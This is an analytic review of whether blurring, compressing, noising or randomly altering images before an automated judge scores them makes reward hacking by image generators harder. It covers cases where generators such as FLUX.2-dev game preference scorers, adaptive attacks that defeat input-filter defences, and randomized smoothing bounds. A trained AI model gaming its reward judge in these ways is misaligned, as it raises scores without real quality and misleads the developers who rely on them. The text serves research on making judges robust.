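# Does deliberately degrading inputs make automated judges harder to game?

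## How automated judges are gamed and what degrading their input means

An automated judge is a model that scores another system's output or states a preference between two candidates. Developers use judges to pick the best of several drafts, compare finished systems and train new ones when human ratings would be too slow or too expensive. A judge that supplies the training signal is usually called a reward model, and the system being trained is called the policy. The judge only approximates the human opinions it replaces, but training pushes the policy towards whatever raises the score. When the score rises but the quality it should measure does not, the policy is gaming the judge, which most technical papers call reward hacking. One proposed remedy is to blur, shrink, compress or add noise to each output before it reaches the judge, in the hope that the score will depend on coarse content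 rather than exploitable detail.

### A generator trained to please a scorer

Image generation offers a good running example. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, built a web app where people typed a prompt, received images and marked the one they liked better. From those choices they trained PickScore, which takes a prompt and an image and returns a single number. PickScore builds on CLIP, a kind of network that learns to match images with captions, and *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) puts its training data at roughly 500,000 pairwise choices. Scorers of this sort commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the gap between two scores fixes the probability that a person prefers one image to the other:

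P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(x) is the score of image x for a given prompt. Equal scores mean even odds, and a gap of 2 means that about 88% of people should prefer the higher-scoring image. Training adjusts r until these probabilities fit the recorded votes.

In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) then used such scorers as judges to train FLUX.2-dev, an image generator with 32 billion parameters. They tried PickScore and their own scorer, which they had trained on about 5 million votes from Arena, a public site where users compare the outputs of competing models. At each step the generator produced 24 images for each of 48 prompts, and the judge scored all 1,152. Training then made the generator more likely to produce images like those that scored above the average for their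 prompt and less likely to produce images like those that scored below it.

When either preference scorer was the only reward, the score kept rising while image quality soon levelled off and then fell. To measure quality, Ban and colleagues had a separate model, Gemini-3.5-flash, compare the trained generator's images with the original's. Even the best of five saved versions won only 50.7% of comparisons after training on the Arena scorer and 46.1% after training on PickScore, so training had brought roughly no improvement. A second generator, Ideogram 4, did much worse, at 26.6% and 33.4%, although its training included an extra reward for legible lettering. *DiT-Reward* (2026) reports a similar run with another scorer, in which the score rose from −0.94 to 5.06 and the pictures ended up stiff and cluttered.

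Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, write r* for people's true preference and r for the scorer's approximation of it. Gaming is then a rise in r without a matching rise in r*. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires people to find the images worse or notice undesirable patterns in them. The looser definition seems more useful, because a score that rises without a matching rise in preference already misleads anyone who relies on it.

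### What each kind of degradation removes

Degradation is any change T that removes or scrambles information in an output x before judging. An ordinary judge computes r(x), and a degraded judge computes r(T(x)). The network r can be the same in both cases. The judge still receives the intact prompt, and the user still receives the original image x. If T is random, the score varies between calls, and a developer can use a single score or average many.

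Most image degradations act on spatial frequency. Any picture is a sum of waves of light and dark, each with its own length, direction and strength, and spatial frequency is the number of cycles of a wave that fit into a given distance. A sky that fades from pale to dark across the whole frame is less than one cycle per image, while the weave of a jacket may have hundreds. Low frequencies carry the layout and large shapes, and high frequencies carry edges, hair, skin texture and small print. A grid 1,024 pixels wide can hold at most 512 cycles across its width, because each cycle needs at least one light pixel and one dark one. In natural images, most of the strength is in the low frequencies, and it falls steeply as frequency rises. *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2025) calls this pattern the Fourier power law.

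A low-pass filter, such as a blur, keeps low frequencies and weakens or removes high ones. A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, with weights that follow a bell curve of width σ. A wave of f cycles per pixel keeps a fraction e^(−2π²σ²f²) of its strength. With σ at 4 pixels, a wave 128 pixels long keeps 98%, one 21 pixels long keeps about half, and one 8 pixels long keeps less than 1%. Detail fades gradually as waves get shorter, and is lost completely only when brightness is rounded to whole levels.

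Downsampling stores the image in fewer pixels. Shrinking a 1,024 by 1,024 image to 224 by 224 takes it from 1,048,576 pixels to 50,176, about 4.8% of the original, and the finest wave the grid can hold drops from 512 cycles across to 112. The usual input size of the CLIP network inside PickScore is also 224 by 224, so PickScore already judges a shrunken copy of any larger image. The FLUX.2 generator still gamed it. The training images in that case were 512 by 512, so the copy kept about 19% of their pixels. For a judge like this, the question is how much degradation beyond this built-in shrinking helps.

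Shrinking an image correctly means blurring it first, and blurring it more the more it shrinks. Otherwise, fine patterns reappear as false coarse ones, an effect called aliasing, which is why a brick wall in a badly reduced photograph shows broad swirling bands. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, found that commonly used software applies the same narrow blur however much the image shrinks. A judge that receives images shrunk by such software can still respond to detail that the shrinking was supposed to remove.

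JPEG compression cuts an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, and rounds the strength of every pattern, generally more coarsely for the finer ones. Weak fine detail rounds to zero and strong fine detail remains, whereas a blur weakens both in the same proportion. People barely notice moderate compression, but it can change automated scores. Parmar and colleagues showed that compressing generated images can improve their Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard measure of how closely generated images resemble real ones, if the real training images were also JPEGs.

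Adding noise to an image masks detail without deleting it. Independent random values on each pixel have equal strength at every frequency, and natural images are weak at high frequencies, so fine detail is masked first. *Generative Modelling With Inverse Heat Dissipation* (2022) gives the expected power at each frequency as the image's own power plus the variance of the noise, so components below that variance are effectively lost. A single draw of noise therefore behaves much like a soft low-pass filter. This no longer holds when scores are averaged over many draws, because the random parts cancel and weak detail can affect the average score again.

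Ban and colleagues added a little noise to every image on which they trained the Arena scorer, along with slight random shifts in colour and brightness, to make it less sensitive to low-level image statistics. The score still diverged from quality. This is only weak evidence against degradation as a remedy, because the noise was far milder than any blur a person would notice. Its standard deviation was 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.3 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. They also did not report a scorer trained without the noise for comparison.

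### Attacks designed with and without knowledge of the filter

Much of the evidence on filtered inputs comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gives a wrong answer. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defines an adversarial example for a classifier f and an image x with true label y as a second image x′ that is very close to x but for which f(x′) ≠ y. The equivalent for a scorer is an x′ that looks no better than x but scores much higher.

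Kim and Sim treat gaming as a form of adversarial attack. They trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 on one scorer, HPSv2, and tracked how far the HPSv2 score dropped under the worst small change to an image's pixels. As the score became more fragile, the images scored lower on two other scorers, PickScore (correlation of −0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67). This fits the analogy, but all of these quantities drift during the same training, and the two scorers standing in for human preference were also automated judges. The analogy is also limited because an adversarial example has to stay close to the original image, while the generator can change the whole picture.

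How well a filter protects a judge depends heavily on what the attacker knows about the filter. An image optimised against the bare judge r will fail to fool r(T(x)) if the trick relies on detail that T removes. An adaptive attack is designed with the defence in mind, which here means optimising r(T(x)) directly. Tramèr and colleagues got around all thirteen published defences they examined, even though the inventors of nearly all of them had done some adaptive testing. They also advise including any pre-processing step in the attack wherever possible. They studied classifiers rather than preference scorers, but a blur in front of a scorer is the same kind of pre-processing step.

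### Training against a degraded judge, or only checking with one

When a judge that sees degraded images supplies the training reward, training acts as an adaptive attack on that judge from the first step, even if nobody intended one. The reward depends only on how the degraded copies score, so the policy shifts towards images whose degraded copies score well, even without a description of the blur.

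A degraded judge can also be used only to check a policy that was trained against a different judge. There is no particular reason for tricks tuned to one judge to work on another judge that sees blurred inputs, but if they fail, it is hard to tell whether the blur or the change of judge was responsible. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the generator Janus-Pro on HPS, a preference scorer of the same family as PickScore. The HPS score and a related aesthetic score rose, but measures of whether the right objects appeared in the right places fell, and PickScore did not improve steadily. None of this involved deliberate degradation, so a blurred checker that catches a gaming policy has to be compared with a sharp checker before the blur gets any credit. The test is weaker still if the checker is just the training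 judge with blurred inputs, since any trick that works through coarse content will probably pass.

A checker can also lose its independence through repeated use, because a developer who keeps revising a recipe until the checker approves is slowly training against it. Ban and colleagues chose the best of five saved versions by Gemini's verdicts, so Gemini acted as a weak training signal. They then repeated the comparisons with GPT-5.4 and finally submitted selected models to human voters on Arena.

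### Three meanings of "harder to game"

A claim that degradation makes a judge harder to game may mean only that undeserved score increases get smaller. One can test this by having an attacker alter an image without improving it, then comparing the increases in r(x) and r(T(x)). This meaning is the easiest to measure, but also the easiest to satisfy for a bad reason, since a judge that gives every image the same score shows no undeserved increase. Heavy blur can push a judge in that direction by narrowing the gap between the scores of good and bad images, so the size of an increase means little unless it is compared with that gap.

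A stricter meaning of "harder to game" is that the judge still ranks images as people do, including images built to fool it. Judges often fail at this even when they see sharp images. Hong and colleagues used human judgment to assemble 202 pairs, each matching an image free of visible flaws with a flawed one for the same prompt. HPS scored the clean image higher in 53% of pairs, ImageReward in 68% (counting ties as half), and a widely used aesthetic scorer in 42%, which is below chance. Blur could easily lower these figures where the flaw is small. It could also shift scores for reasons unrelated to quality or gaming, because scorers react to pixel changes in themselves. In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Xu (2026) lightened and darkened the skin in photographs of 210 real faces. PickScore and LAION-Aesthetics gave lower scores after a change in either direction, while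 HPSv2 and ImageReward showed no such pattern.

For a developer, the most important meaning of "harder to game" is better final outputs. To test for this, a developer can train one policy on scores of the original images, r(x), and another on scores of degraded images, r(T(x)), then have people vote between the sharp images each produces. A judge could pass the other tests and fail this one, because a policy rewarded only for coarse content has no incentive to get the fine detail right. In human votes of this kind, Ban and colleagues' final version of FLUX.2-dev scored 69 Elo points above the original, which corresponds to winning about 60% of head-to-head comparisons. The gain came mainly from adding yes-or-no checks on what the prompt had asked for and from averaging two trained models. Images were not deliberately degraded for scoring, so the result is a benchmark for degradation to match,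 not evidence that it works.

### Three views of the remedy

The most common argument for degradation is that removing detail protects the judge, because coarse content is hard to fake and tricks depend on fine detail. In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024), for example, the generator learned to produce over-detailed images full of high-frequency noise. Another argument is that randomness protects the judge, because a finely tuned trick stops working reliably when the input changes unpredictably at every call, or when the score is averaged over many noised copies. Sceptics answer that r(T(x)), the score on the degraded input, is simply a new target that reflects less of the original. They can point to a proof that plain maximisation of expected reward ends in reward hacking, in this case a collapse onto a very small set of images. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity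 Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) gives this proof and attributes the collapse to maximisation itself rather than to defects in any particular reward.

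## The case for degradation: coarse content is hard to fake

The argument that lost detail protects a judge runs in four steps:

1. Most of what an image means survives in its coarse structure, that is, in the layout, the large shapes and the broad areas of colour.
2. Many of the tricks that raise a judge's score without improving the image rely on fine detail.
3. To fake the coarse structure of a scene, a generator has to produce something close to the scene itself.
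4. A judge that receives only coarse structure therefore costs more to fool than a judge that receives everything.

A generator can repaint the whole image, so the difficulty of faking coarse content depends on which changes raise the score fastest, not on how much of the image has to change. Suppose the prompt asks for fishing boats in a harbour at dusk. If the judge receives the sharp image, extra-crisp rigging and glitter on the water may raise the score more than moving the boats to where they belong. A heavy blur removes the rigging and the glitter. The generator can then gain only by placing dark hulls on a bright band of water under an orange sky, which is a good part of what the user wanted. The argument therefore holds even if coarse tricks exist, as long as they are harder to find than real improvements.

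Some generators learn to produce over-detailed, noisy images, which makes the claim about fine detail plausible, but only experiments on networks can settle it. Older evidence from experiments on human vision supports the claim that meaning survives in coarse structure.

### What people recognise in coarse images

Psychologists use the word gist for what a person grasps from a single glance at a scene. Oliva and Torralba (2006), in *Building the Gist of a Scene*, put a glance at about 200 milliseconds and write that the gist usually includes the kind of place, a few objects and the layout of the space.

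Torralba, Fergus and Freeman (2008), in *80 million tiny images*, measured how far they could shrink a photograph before people stopped recognising the scene. Six people sorted 585 colour photographs into 15 categories, such as kitchen and forest. Each photograph appeared at one of five resolutions, from 8 by 8 pixels to 256 by 256, enlarged smoothly to avoid distracting blocky pixels. At 32 by 32, performance was only 7% lower than at 256 by 256, with 1/64 of the pixels. Below 32 by 32, it fell rapidly. Six other people sorted greyscale versions and needed about 64 by 64 pixels.

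A grid of 32 by 32 pixels holds at most 16 cycles across its width. PickScore, the preference scorer from the running example, normally receives 49 times as many pixels. If a judge only had to name the scene, a developer could degrade its input much further than the built-in shrinking does.

People can recognize objects as well as scenes at this size. *How many pixels make an image?* (Torralba, 2009) found that observers could report four or five of the objects in a 32 by 32 image with 80% accuracy. In the earlier study, four people looked for cars in photographs whose shorter side was 32 pixels. They missed around 10% of the cars but still clearly beat the best programs from a 2006 computer vision contest, which had the full-resolution images.

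Torralba and colleagues tested only recognition, and they warn that low-resolution images are not enough for every visual task. Preference scoring is a rather different task, because a generator in training produces many images for the same prompt, and most images from a good generator have the same gist. A judge given only the gist can pick out a harbour scene with no boats, but it cannot do much to choose among twenty harbour scenes that all have them.

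### Whether vision works from coarse to fine

A supporter of degradation might also point out that people seem to use coarse content first. Schyns and Oliva (1994) tested this in *From Blobs to Boundary Edges* with hybrid images, which combine the low spatial frequencies of one scene with the high frequencies of another. The coarse scene kept frequencies up to 8 cycles per image and the fine one kept those above 24. For example, a hybrid of a coarse city and a fine highway looks like a highway up close and like a city when the viewer squints or steps back. People matched a hybrid to its coarse scene when it appeared for 30 milliseconds and to its fine scene when it appeared for 150 milliseconds. They did not notice that the image had two interpretations. Schyns and Oliva concluded that coarse blobs give a quick, rough estimate of the scene, which fine information then refines or refutes.

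A judge that never receives the fine detail cannot use it to refute a wrong first estimate. Later work also made the coarse-to-fine order look less fixed. Oliva and Schyns (1997), in *Coarse blobs or fine edges?*, note that people could match a scene from its fine detail alone after 30 milliseconds, provided no coarse scene competed with it. They argue that people choose the scale that suits the task. In related experiments, people favoured low frequencies to read the emotion on a face, but used either low or high frequencies to tell the gender of the same faces. Human vision therefore has no permanent low-pass filter for a developer to copy.

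Studies of very brief exposures often appear alongside the work on blur. Greene and Oliva (2009), in *The Briefest of Glances*, measured how long a photograph has to stay on screen for people to answer questions about it with 75% accuracy. The times ranged from 19 to 67 milliseconds, and performance peaked at about 100 milliseconds. People needed less exposure to classify a place as large or navigable than as a mountain or a lake.

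Other experiments give a different order. In *Actions at a glance* (2025), people described what they had seen in their own words, and half of their descriptions were correct at 61 milliseconds for actions, 68 for objects and 84 for scenes. *Animal Detection Precedes Access to Scene Category* (2012) reports that people detect an animal before they have access to the type of scene. The argument for degradation can still hold, because it requires only that coarse images carry meaning, not that people grasp that meaning first. But a picture shown briefly is still sharp, so fast recognition is only indirect evidence about coarse structure.

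### Gist is not the same as a blurred image

Oliva and Torralba (2001), in *Modeling the Shape of the Scene*, tried to identify which overall properties people use to group scenes. Seventeen observers split 81 pictures into two groups, then four, then eight, with instructions to use overall structure and ignore particular objects and scene names. At some stage, 83% of them used openness and 77% used naturalness (whether a place is natural or man-made). Oliva and Torralba settled on five properties: naturalness, openness, roughness, expansion (how strongly parallel lines converge with distance) and ruggedness (how far the ground departs from flat). They then built a model that estimates these properties without identifying any object. It places streets close to other streets and coasts close to other coasts.

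This fits the claim that layout carries meaning, but it doesn't make blur the right way to extract layout. Much of what distinguishes a forest is fine texture spread over the whole picture, and in city scenes, fine detail increases with the volume of the space. Oliva and Torralba state in their 2006 paper that "global" and "local" do not mean low and high frequencies. Their method applies filters at several scales, including fine ones, and averages the strength of each filter's response over a coarse grid of between 2 by 2 and 16 by 16 cells. The resulting description records roughly how much fine texture each region contains, but not the exact position of each edge.

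A Gaussian blur, by contrast, removes the fine texture itself. A judge working from gist in Oliva and Torralba's sense would need that coarse map of texture. A generator could still raise its score with such a judge by adding texture to the right regions, whether or not the texture looked like leaves or bricks.

### How much of the scene a fake has to contain

A picture in the same paper is a counterexample to the claim that faking coarse content means producing the content. Blurred to 8 cycles per image, the picture looks like a street, and viewers confidently describe its cars, buildings and sky. At full resolution, the buildings turn out to be furniture, and almost 30% of the pixels belong to an indoor scene. Oliva and Torralba present the mistake as a sign of how strongly layout constrains what people take the parts to be, not as a defect of vision.

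A judge that made the same mistake would give an undeserved score. Still, the picture has the layout of a street, with large upright blocks where the buildings should be, so the premise holds up fairly well for layout. It holds up much less well for objects. When Torralba and colleagues cut some of the smallest correctly recognised objects out of their 32 by 32 scenes, nobody could identify them in isolation, so people had recognised them almost entirely from context. A person who reports a chair beside a blurred desk is partly guessing, because desks usually have chairs. If a judge guessed the same way, a generator could earn credit for a chair by painting a chair-sized smudge.

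Hybrid images are a more deliberate fake. A judge with a cut-off just above 8 cycles per image would score the city, while a user who looked for more than a moment would see the highway. A generator may or may not produce anything like a hybrid during training, but the coarse score would not discourage it.

Degrading inputs too heavily may weaken the protection. Weizmann USA's *Advancing Technology* describes experiments in which Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and colleagues asked thousands of online participants to identify images cropped or reduced in resolution step by step. Near the smallest recognisable version of an image, a small further change could cause a large drop in recognition. A full-size photograph of a horse contains many separate signs that it shows a horse. Near the limit only a few remain, and a judge that relied on them might be easier to manipulate.

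### Early defences that simplified the input

Computer scientists turned the idea into defences for image classifiers from about 2016. Dziugaite and colleagues proposed compressing every image as a JPEG before classification, reasoning that an adversarial alteration makes a photograph less typical of natural images and that compression might reverse this. They reported that compression often undid small alterations but was not enough for larger ones. Guo and colleagues compared several transformations, including JPEG compression, coarser colour values and rebuilding the picture from patches of clean images. They reported the strongest protection from methods that rebuild the picture, particularly when they had also trained the classifier on transformed images.

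Xu, Evans and Qi used degradation to detect adversarial inputs. Their method, feature squeezing, runs the classifier on the original and on simplified copies, for example with fewer colour levels or some smoothing, and flags the input if the answers differ too much. They expected the classifier to give nearly the same answer for an ordinary photograph and its simplified copies, but different answers for an adversarial image once simplification had disrupted the changes meant to fool it.

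The equivalent alarm for a judge would go off when |r(x) − r(T(x))|, the gap between the sharp and degraded scores, exceeds some threshold. The judge could still use the sharp image for ordinary scoring. But a large gap is harder to interpret for a judge than for a classifier. A classifier should give a picture of a dog the same label after it is blurred, while a judge should probably give a detailed portrait a lower score. A large gap could therefore mean either gaming or good work, so a developer would first have to learn how large the gap usually is for good images.

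These proposals are mainly of historical interest here. They show how natural the idea seemed to people working on adversarial examples, but they concern classifiers, and the original results look much less reassuring after later attacks designed with knowledge of the filters.

### Adversarial images shown to people

If people are hard to fool because they rely on gist, an image altered to fool networks should not sway them, especially when they have time only for the gist. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They paired cats with dogs, spiders with snakes, and broccoli with cabbage, and altered each photograph so that a group of ten networks would assign it to the other class in its pair. They changed no pixel by more than 32 of the 256 brightness levels. They also added a layer in front of each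 network that imitates the eye by blurring the image more away from the centre of gaze, and optimised the alteration through that blur.

Thirty-eight people then saw each picture for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions, followed by ten high-contrast masks of 20 milliseconds each. They pressed a button to choose between two classes. Since any added noise makes a picture harder to recognise, Elsayed and colleagues also tested the alteration upside down as a control. The intended version fooled two other networks between 57% and 89% of the time, while the upside-down version changed their answers on fewer than 1.5% of images.

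Most people were also less accurate on the intended version than on the control, 22 of 35 in the sessions with cats and dogs and 23 of 32 in the sessions with vegetables. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the same data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* and estimated that errors rose by 4 to 9 percentage points on average. In another part of the experiment, neither answer was correct. For example, people might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. They chose the class the alteration targeted more often than chance, which is difficult to explain by a general loss of image quality.

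People pick up the gist of an image in 63 milliseconds, so these participants had little else to go on, yet the alteration still swayed them. It had also passed through a simulated blur. Elsayed and colleagues noticed informally that the alterations tended to disrupt the edges of objects with mid-frequency patterns, strengthen other edges and change textures. The changes that affected people were evidently not confined to the very finest detail.

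Elsayed and colleagues concluded that people without a time limit are not fooled, and suggested that slower feedback connections in the brain may protect them. If so, people are harder to fool when they can process more of the image, which counts against trying to protect a judge by showing it less. But a later check makes the contrast less clear. When Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 people unlimited time with the cats and dogs, errors were still 13.5% on the altered images, against 8.9% on the control. They acknowledge that such large alterations may simply cover up some of the features that distinguish a cat from a dog.

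Their main experiments therefore used much smaller alterations, of 2 to 16 brightness levels, and again set no time limit. Each trial showed two nearly identical versions of one picture. In one experiment the picture might be an omelette, with one version altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and people chose which looked more like a cat. Nearly 400 people took part in each of three experiments of this kind. On average they chose the version the networks favoured about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. With alterations of only 2 levels, people in the experiment with the omelette agreed with the networks on 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a network not used to design the alterations.

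Both pictures in such a pair have the gist of an omelette, so people can't use gist to answer the question. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that anyone can change what people take a scene to be. In a direct classification task, people made relatively few errors even with alterations of 16 levels. The paired comparison is closer to the task of a preference judge, which also has to choose between two images with much the same content. In that comparison, a slight pattern unrelated to the content tilted people's choices a little.

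Although the alterations were small, they did not necessarily consist only of fine detail. Veerabadran and colleagues designed them to keep working when the picture was rotated, shifted or shrunk to as little as half its width, and halving the width removes the highest frequencies. They also did not detect a reliably strong benefit from adding the simulated blur of the eye to the networks. Elsayed and colleagues had suspected that the blur was important, and in their illustration with a single cat picture, the alteration looked less like a dog without it.

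The gap between 52% and 85.3% is still the most encouraging result here for supporters of degradation. People clearly give the main content of a picture far more weight than networks do. But Veerabadran and colleagues offer four likely reasons for the difference, none of which blurring a network's input would reproduce: people learn from richer surroundings, use vision for many purposes, represent objects in three dimensions, and have extensive feedback connections in the visual system.

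### What people can recognise and what a network uses

The gist experiments show that people can recognise coarse images. The argument for degradation also assumes that a network given coarse images relies on the same cues as people do, and experiments on people alone cannot show that.

Researchers disagree about how much human and machine vision have in common, even when the images are sharp. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could reliably anticipate the labels machines gave to many kinds of adversarial image, including some that look like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that the agreement was weak and varied a lot between people and images. They attributed much of the remaining agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such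 as colour. When they controlled for factors such as the choice of images and the answer options, agreement fell to near chance.

The same divergence can still occur with coarse images. A 32 by 32 pixel colour image consists of 3,072 numbers, and Torralba and colleagues calculate that about 10^7400 such images are possible, nearly all of which look like noise. A network trained on tiny images can use any regularity in those numbers that helps predict people's votes, including ones no person would notice. The car experiment already showed that having information does not guarantee using it well, since the vision programs had every cue available to the people with tiny images, and many more, and still did worse.

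Raju and Lipasti (2019), in *BlurNet*, report a small experiment that distinguishes between the two claims. They used an attack that added computer-designed black and white stickers to the stop signs in 40 photographs. The stickers fooled a traffic-sign classifier 90% of the time. They then put a blur in front of the same classifier and reused the stickers, which the attack had designed without the blur. Averaging over 3 by 3 pixels reduced the success rate only to 87.5%, and averaging over 5 by 5 pixels reduced it to 67.5%. With either blur, the classifier still labelled every clean stop sign correctly.

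So the classifier could recognise a blurred stop sign well, but the stickers still fooled it about two times in three, probably because they are broad patches rather than fine noise. Raju and Lipasti found no significant difference between the frequency content of a sign with stickers and one without. Blurring the output of the network's first layer instead cut the attack's success rate to 17.5%, but the classifier then got only 87.5% of the clean signs right. The test covered one kind of sign and one small network trained on sharp images. Training on blurred images might have made the classifier rely more on the sign's overall shape, as drivers presumably do.

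## The case that randomness protects the judge, not the loss of detail

The second argument for degradation is that random changes to the input make a judge harder to game. A blur changes an image the same way every time, so a trick that survives it once, as most of the stickers on Raju and Lipasti's stop signs did, survives it whenever the same image comes back. If the judge instead receives a slightly different version of the image at each call, shifted a few pixels one time and tinted the next, a trick has to work on most of the versions to raise the score reliably. That is harder than making it work on one fixed version. The versions don't have to lose any detail for this to hold, since a photograph shifted by a few pixels keeps almost all of its detail.

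It is tempting to think that the protection comes from surprise. Over a long training run, however, lucky and unlucky draws largely cancel, and the policy shifts towards images that score well on average. A developer who scores one random version of each image therefore trains towards nearly the same target as one who averages over many versions, only with a noisier signal. That target is

r̄(x) = E[r(T(x))]

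where T is a random alteration and E stands for the average over all its possible outcomes. The claim to examine is that r̄ offers fewer cheap tricks than r, even to an optimiser that averages over the same alterations.

### Averaging the CLIP score over altered copies

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021) ran into the problem in *FuseDream* while making pictures from text without training a new model. They took BigGAN, a generator that turns a list of numbers into an image, and adjusted the numbers until CLIP gave the image a high score for the prompt. CLIP converts the prompt and the image into two lists of numbers and scores the match by the cosine of the angle between them. CLIP's weaknesses probably carry over to some extent to PickScore, which builds on it.

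In one run, they started from a picture of a dog and asked for a photo of a cat. The score rose, but the picture still showed a dog, with slightly different colours. They also attacked a natural photograph directly with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel value by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the score. The altered photograph looked almost identical to the original but scored much higher.

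Their remedy, AugCLIP, is the average r̄(x) above, with CLIP's score as r. The alteration T randomly recolours, shifts and resizes the image and cuts out a patch. When they started from the same dog and maximised AugCLIP, the picture quickly turned into a white cat. The plain CLIP score rose by a similar amount in this run, but maximising the plain score did not raise AugCLIP as much.

This asymmetry suggests that a large drop in score after a small shift or a slight change of tint is a better sign of gaming than the gap between sharp and blurred scores. Even a detailed portrait shouldn't lose much from such changes, so a score that depends on the exact position of every pixel is much more suspicious.

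Liu and colleagues attribute the result to the need to fool CLIP on most of the altered copies at once. They add that CLIP's original training included images with varied colours and views, so it can still score the altered copies sensibly. It may not be able to score a heavily blurred copy sensibly.

The dog case is better evidence than a test that reuses attacks made against a different judge, because the optimiser targeted AugCLIP directly. But it is only one image, and BigGAN can only produce images roughly like its training images, which leaves little room for pixel-level attacks. The fast gradient sign method is also a weak attack, since it takes only one step.

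The results of a larger test in the same work were more mixed. Liu and colleagues generated images for 30,000 captions from MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and measured how often a model could pick the right caption out of 100. With CLIP, the best version of their method reached 98.5%, against 82.8% for the real photographs. A model not used in the search picked correctly for 66.1% of the generated images and 68.6% of the photographs. If the generated images had scored higher with CLIP only because they contained fewer things unrelated to their captions, the second model should have done better on them too, so some of the CLIP score was probably undeserved, even after averaging.

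BigSleep, an earlier method guided by CLIP, had a far larger gap, with 91.9% on CLIP and 28.8% on the separate model. Averaging can't be credited with the whole difference, because *FuseDream* also changed the search, for example by choosing its starting points from 10,000 candidates.

### What random crops and shifts leave behind

Crowson, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *VQGAN-CLIP*, used a similar average with a different generator. At each of 400 steps, they took many random crops of the current image, flipped and tilted them, changed their colours and added noise. They did this because the signal from CLIP on a single image was too erratic for steady progress.

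Crowson and colleagues also tried some of the alterations one at a time. Random shifts, rotations and rescaling reduced clutter and unwanted duplicates, perspective changes made the three-dimensional geometry more consistent, and noise helped separate the foreground from the background. Only noise is meant to hide detail, so the improvement from the others supports the view that variation itself helps, although the evidence is sample pictures rather than measurements. Patches of unwanted texture often remained, and they had to add a penalty on the generator's internal numbers to remove them.

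An optimiser has much more freedom if it adjusts the pixels directly. Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024) did this for 3,400 steps in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, with random shifts, rotations, colour changes and noise, and obtained recognisable scenes and faces. Lost detail may partly explain this result, because they also penalised abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. They began with a 64 by 64 image and enlarged it in stages, so the coarse structure formed before there was room for fine detail.

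Their pictures also contained mistakes that averaging would not remove. The prompt "A big dog chasing a small kitten" produced a big kitten chasing a small dog, because CLIP treats a prompt more like a bag of words than a sentence. Shifting the picture or changing its colours doesn't correct this mistake. If r is wrong in the same way on every altered copy, r̄ is wrong in that way too.

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, compared averaging with a different remedy, which was fine-tuning CLIP to withstand worst-case small changes to an image's pixels. They started from a nearly uniform grey image and optimised its pixels to match a prompt. With a single unaltered view, ordinary CLIP produced mainly noise, while the fine-tuned versions produced clearly recognisable features. With 32 altered views at each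 step, even ordinary CLIP produced meaningful pictures, but the fine-tuned versions produced pictures with "significantly less high-frequency noise".

The alterations in that comparison were colour changes, shifts and cut-outs, none of which hides fine detail across the whole picture. A fine texture covering the whole image survives a shift, so averaging over shifts does little to make the optimiser remove it. The leftover noise would be expected if randomness protects a judge only against tricks that the alterations used disturb.

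### What averaging over noise guarantees

For random noise there is a mathematical guarantee. Randomised smoothing replaces a score by its average over noisy copies:

r̄(x) = E[r(x + ε)]

Here ε adds an independent random number to every colour value in the image, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Suppose that r always lies between 0 and 1. Let δ be a change to the image and ‖δ‖ its L2 size, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. Finally, let Φ(z) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, so that Φ(0) = 0.5 and Φ(1.28) is about 0.9. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, turns a share back into a position on the curve. The guarantee is

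|Φ⁻¹(r̄(x + δ)) − Φ⁻¹(r̄(x))| ≤ ‖δ‖ / σ

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a version for class labels. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, and Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, extended it to any score between 0 and 1. One can derive it by looking for the scorer that a given change would fool most:

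1. Let r̄(x) = p. The noisy copies of x form a cloud around x, and the noisy copies of x + δ form an identical cloud that lies ‖δ‖ further along.
2. The scorer that gains most from the move gives a 1 to the images that are relatively more common in the second cloud. With bell-curve noise, these are the images furthest along in the direction of δ. The worst scorer therefore gives 0 on one side of a flat boundary and 1 on the other.
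3. Along that direction, the noise is an ordinary bell curve with standard deviation σ. For the average at x to equal p, the boundary has to lie at a distance of −σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, where a negative distance means behind x.
4. The move brings the cloud ‖δ‖ closer to the boundary, so the average becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ‖δ‖/σ). No other scorer can gain more. Applying Φ⁻¹ gives the bound on increases, and the same argument in reverse gives the bound on decreases.

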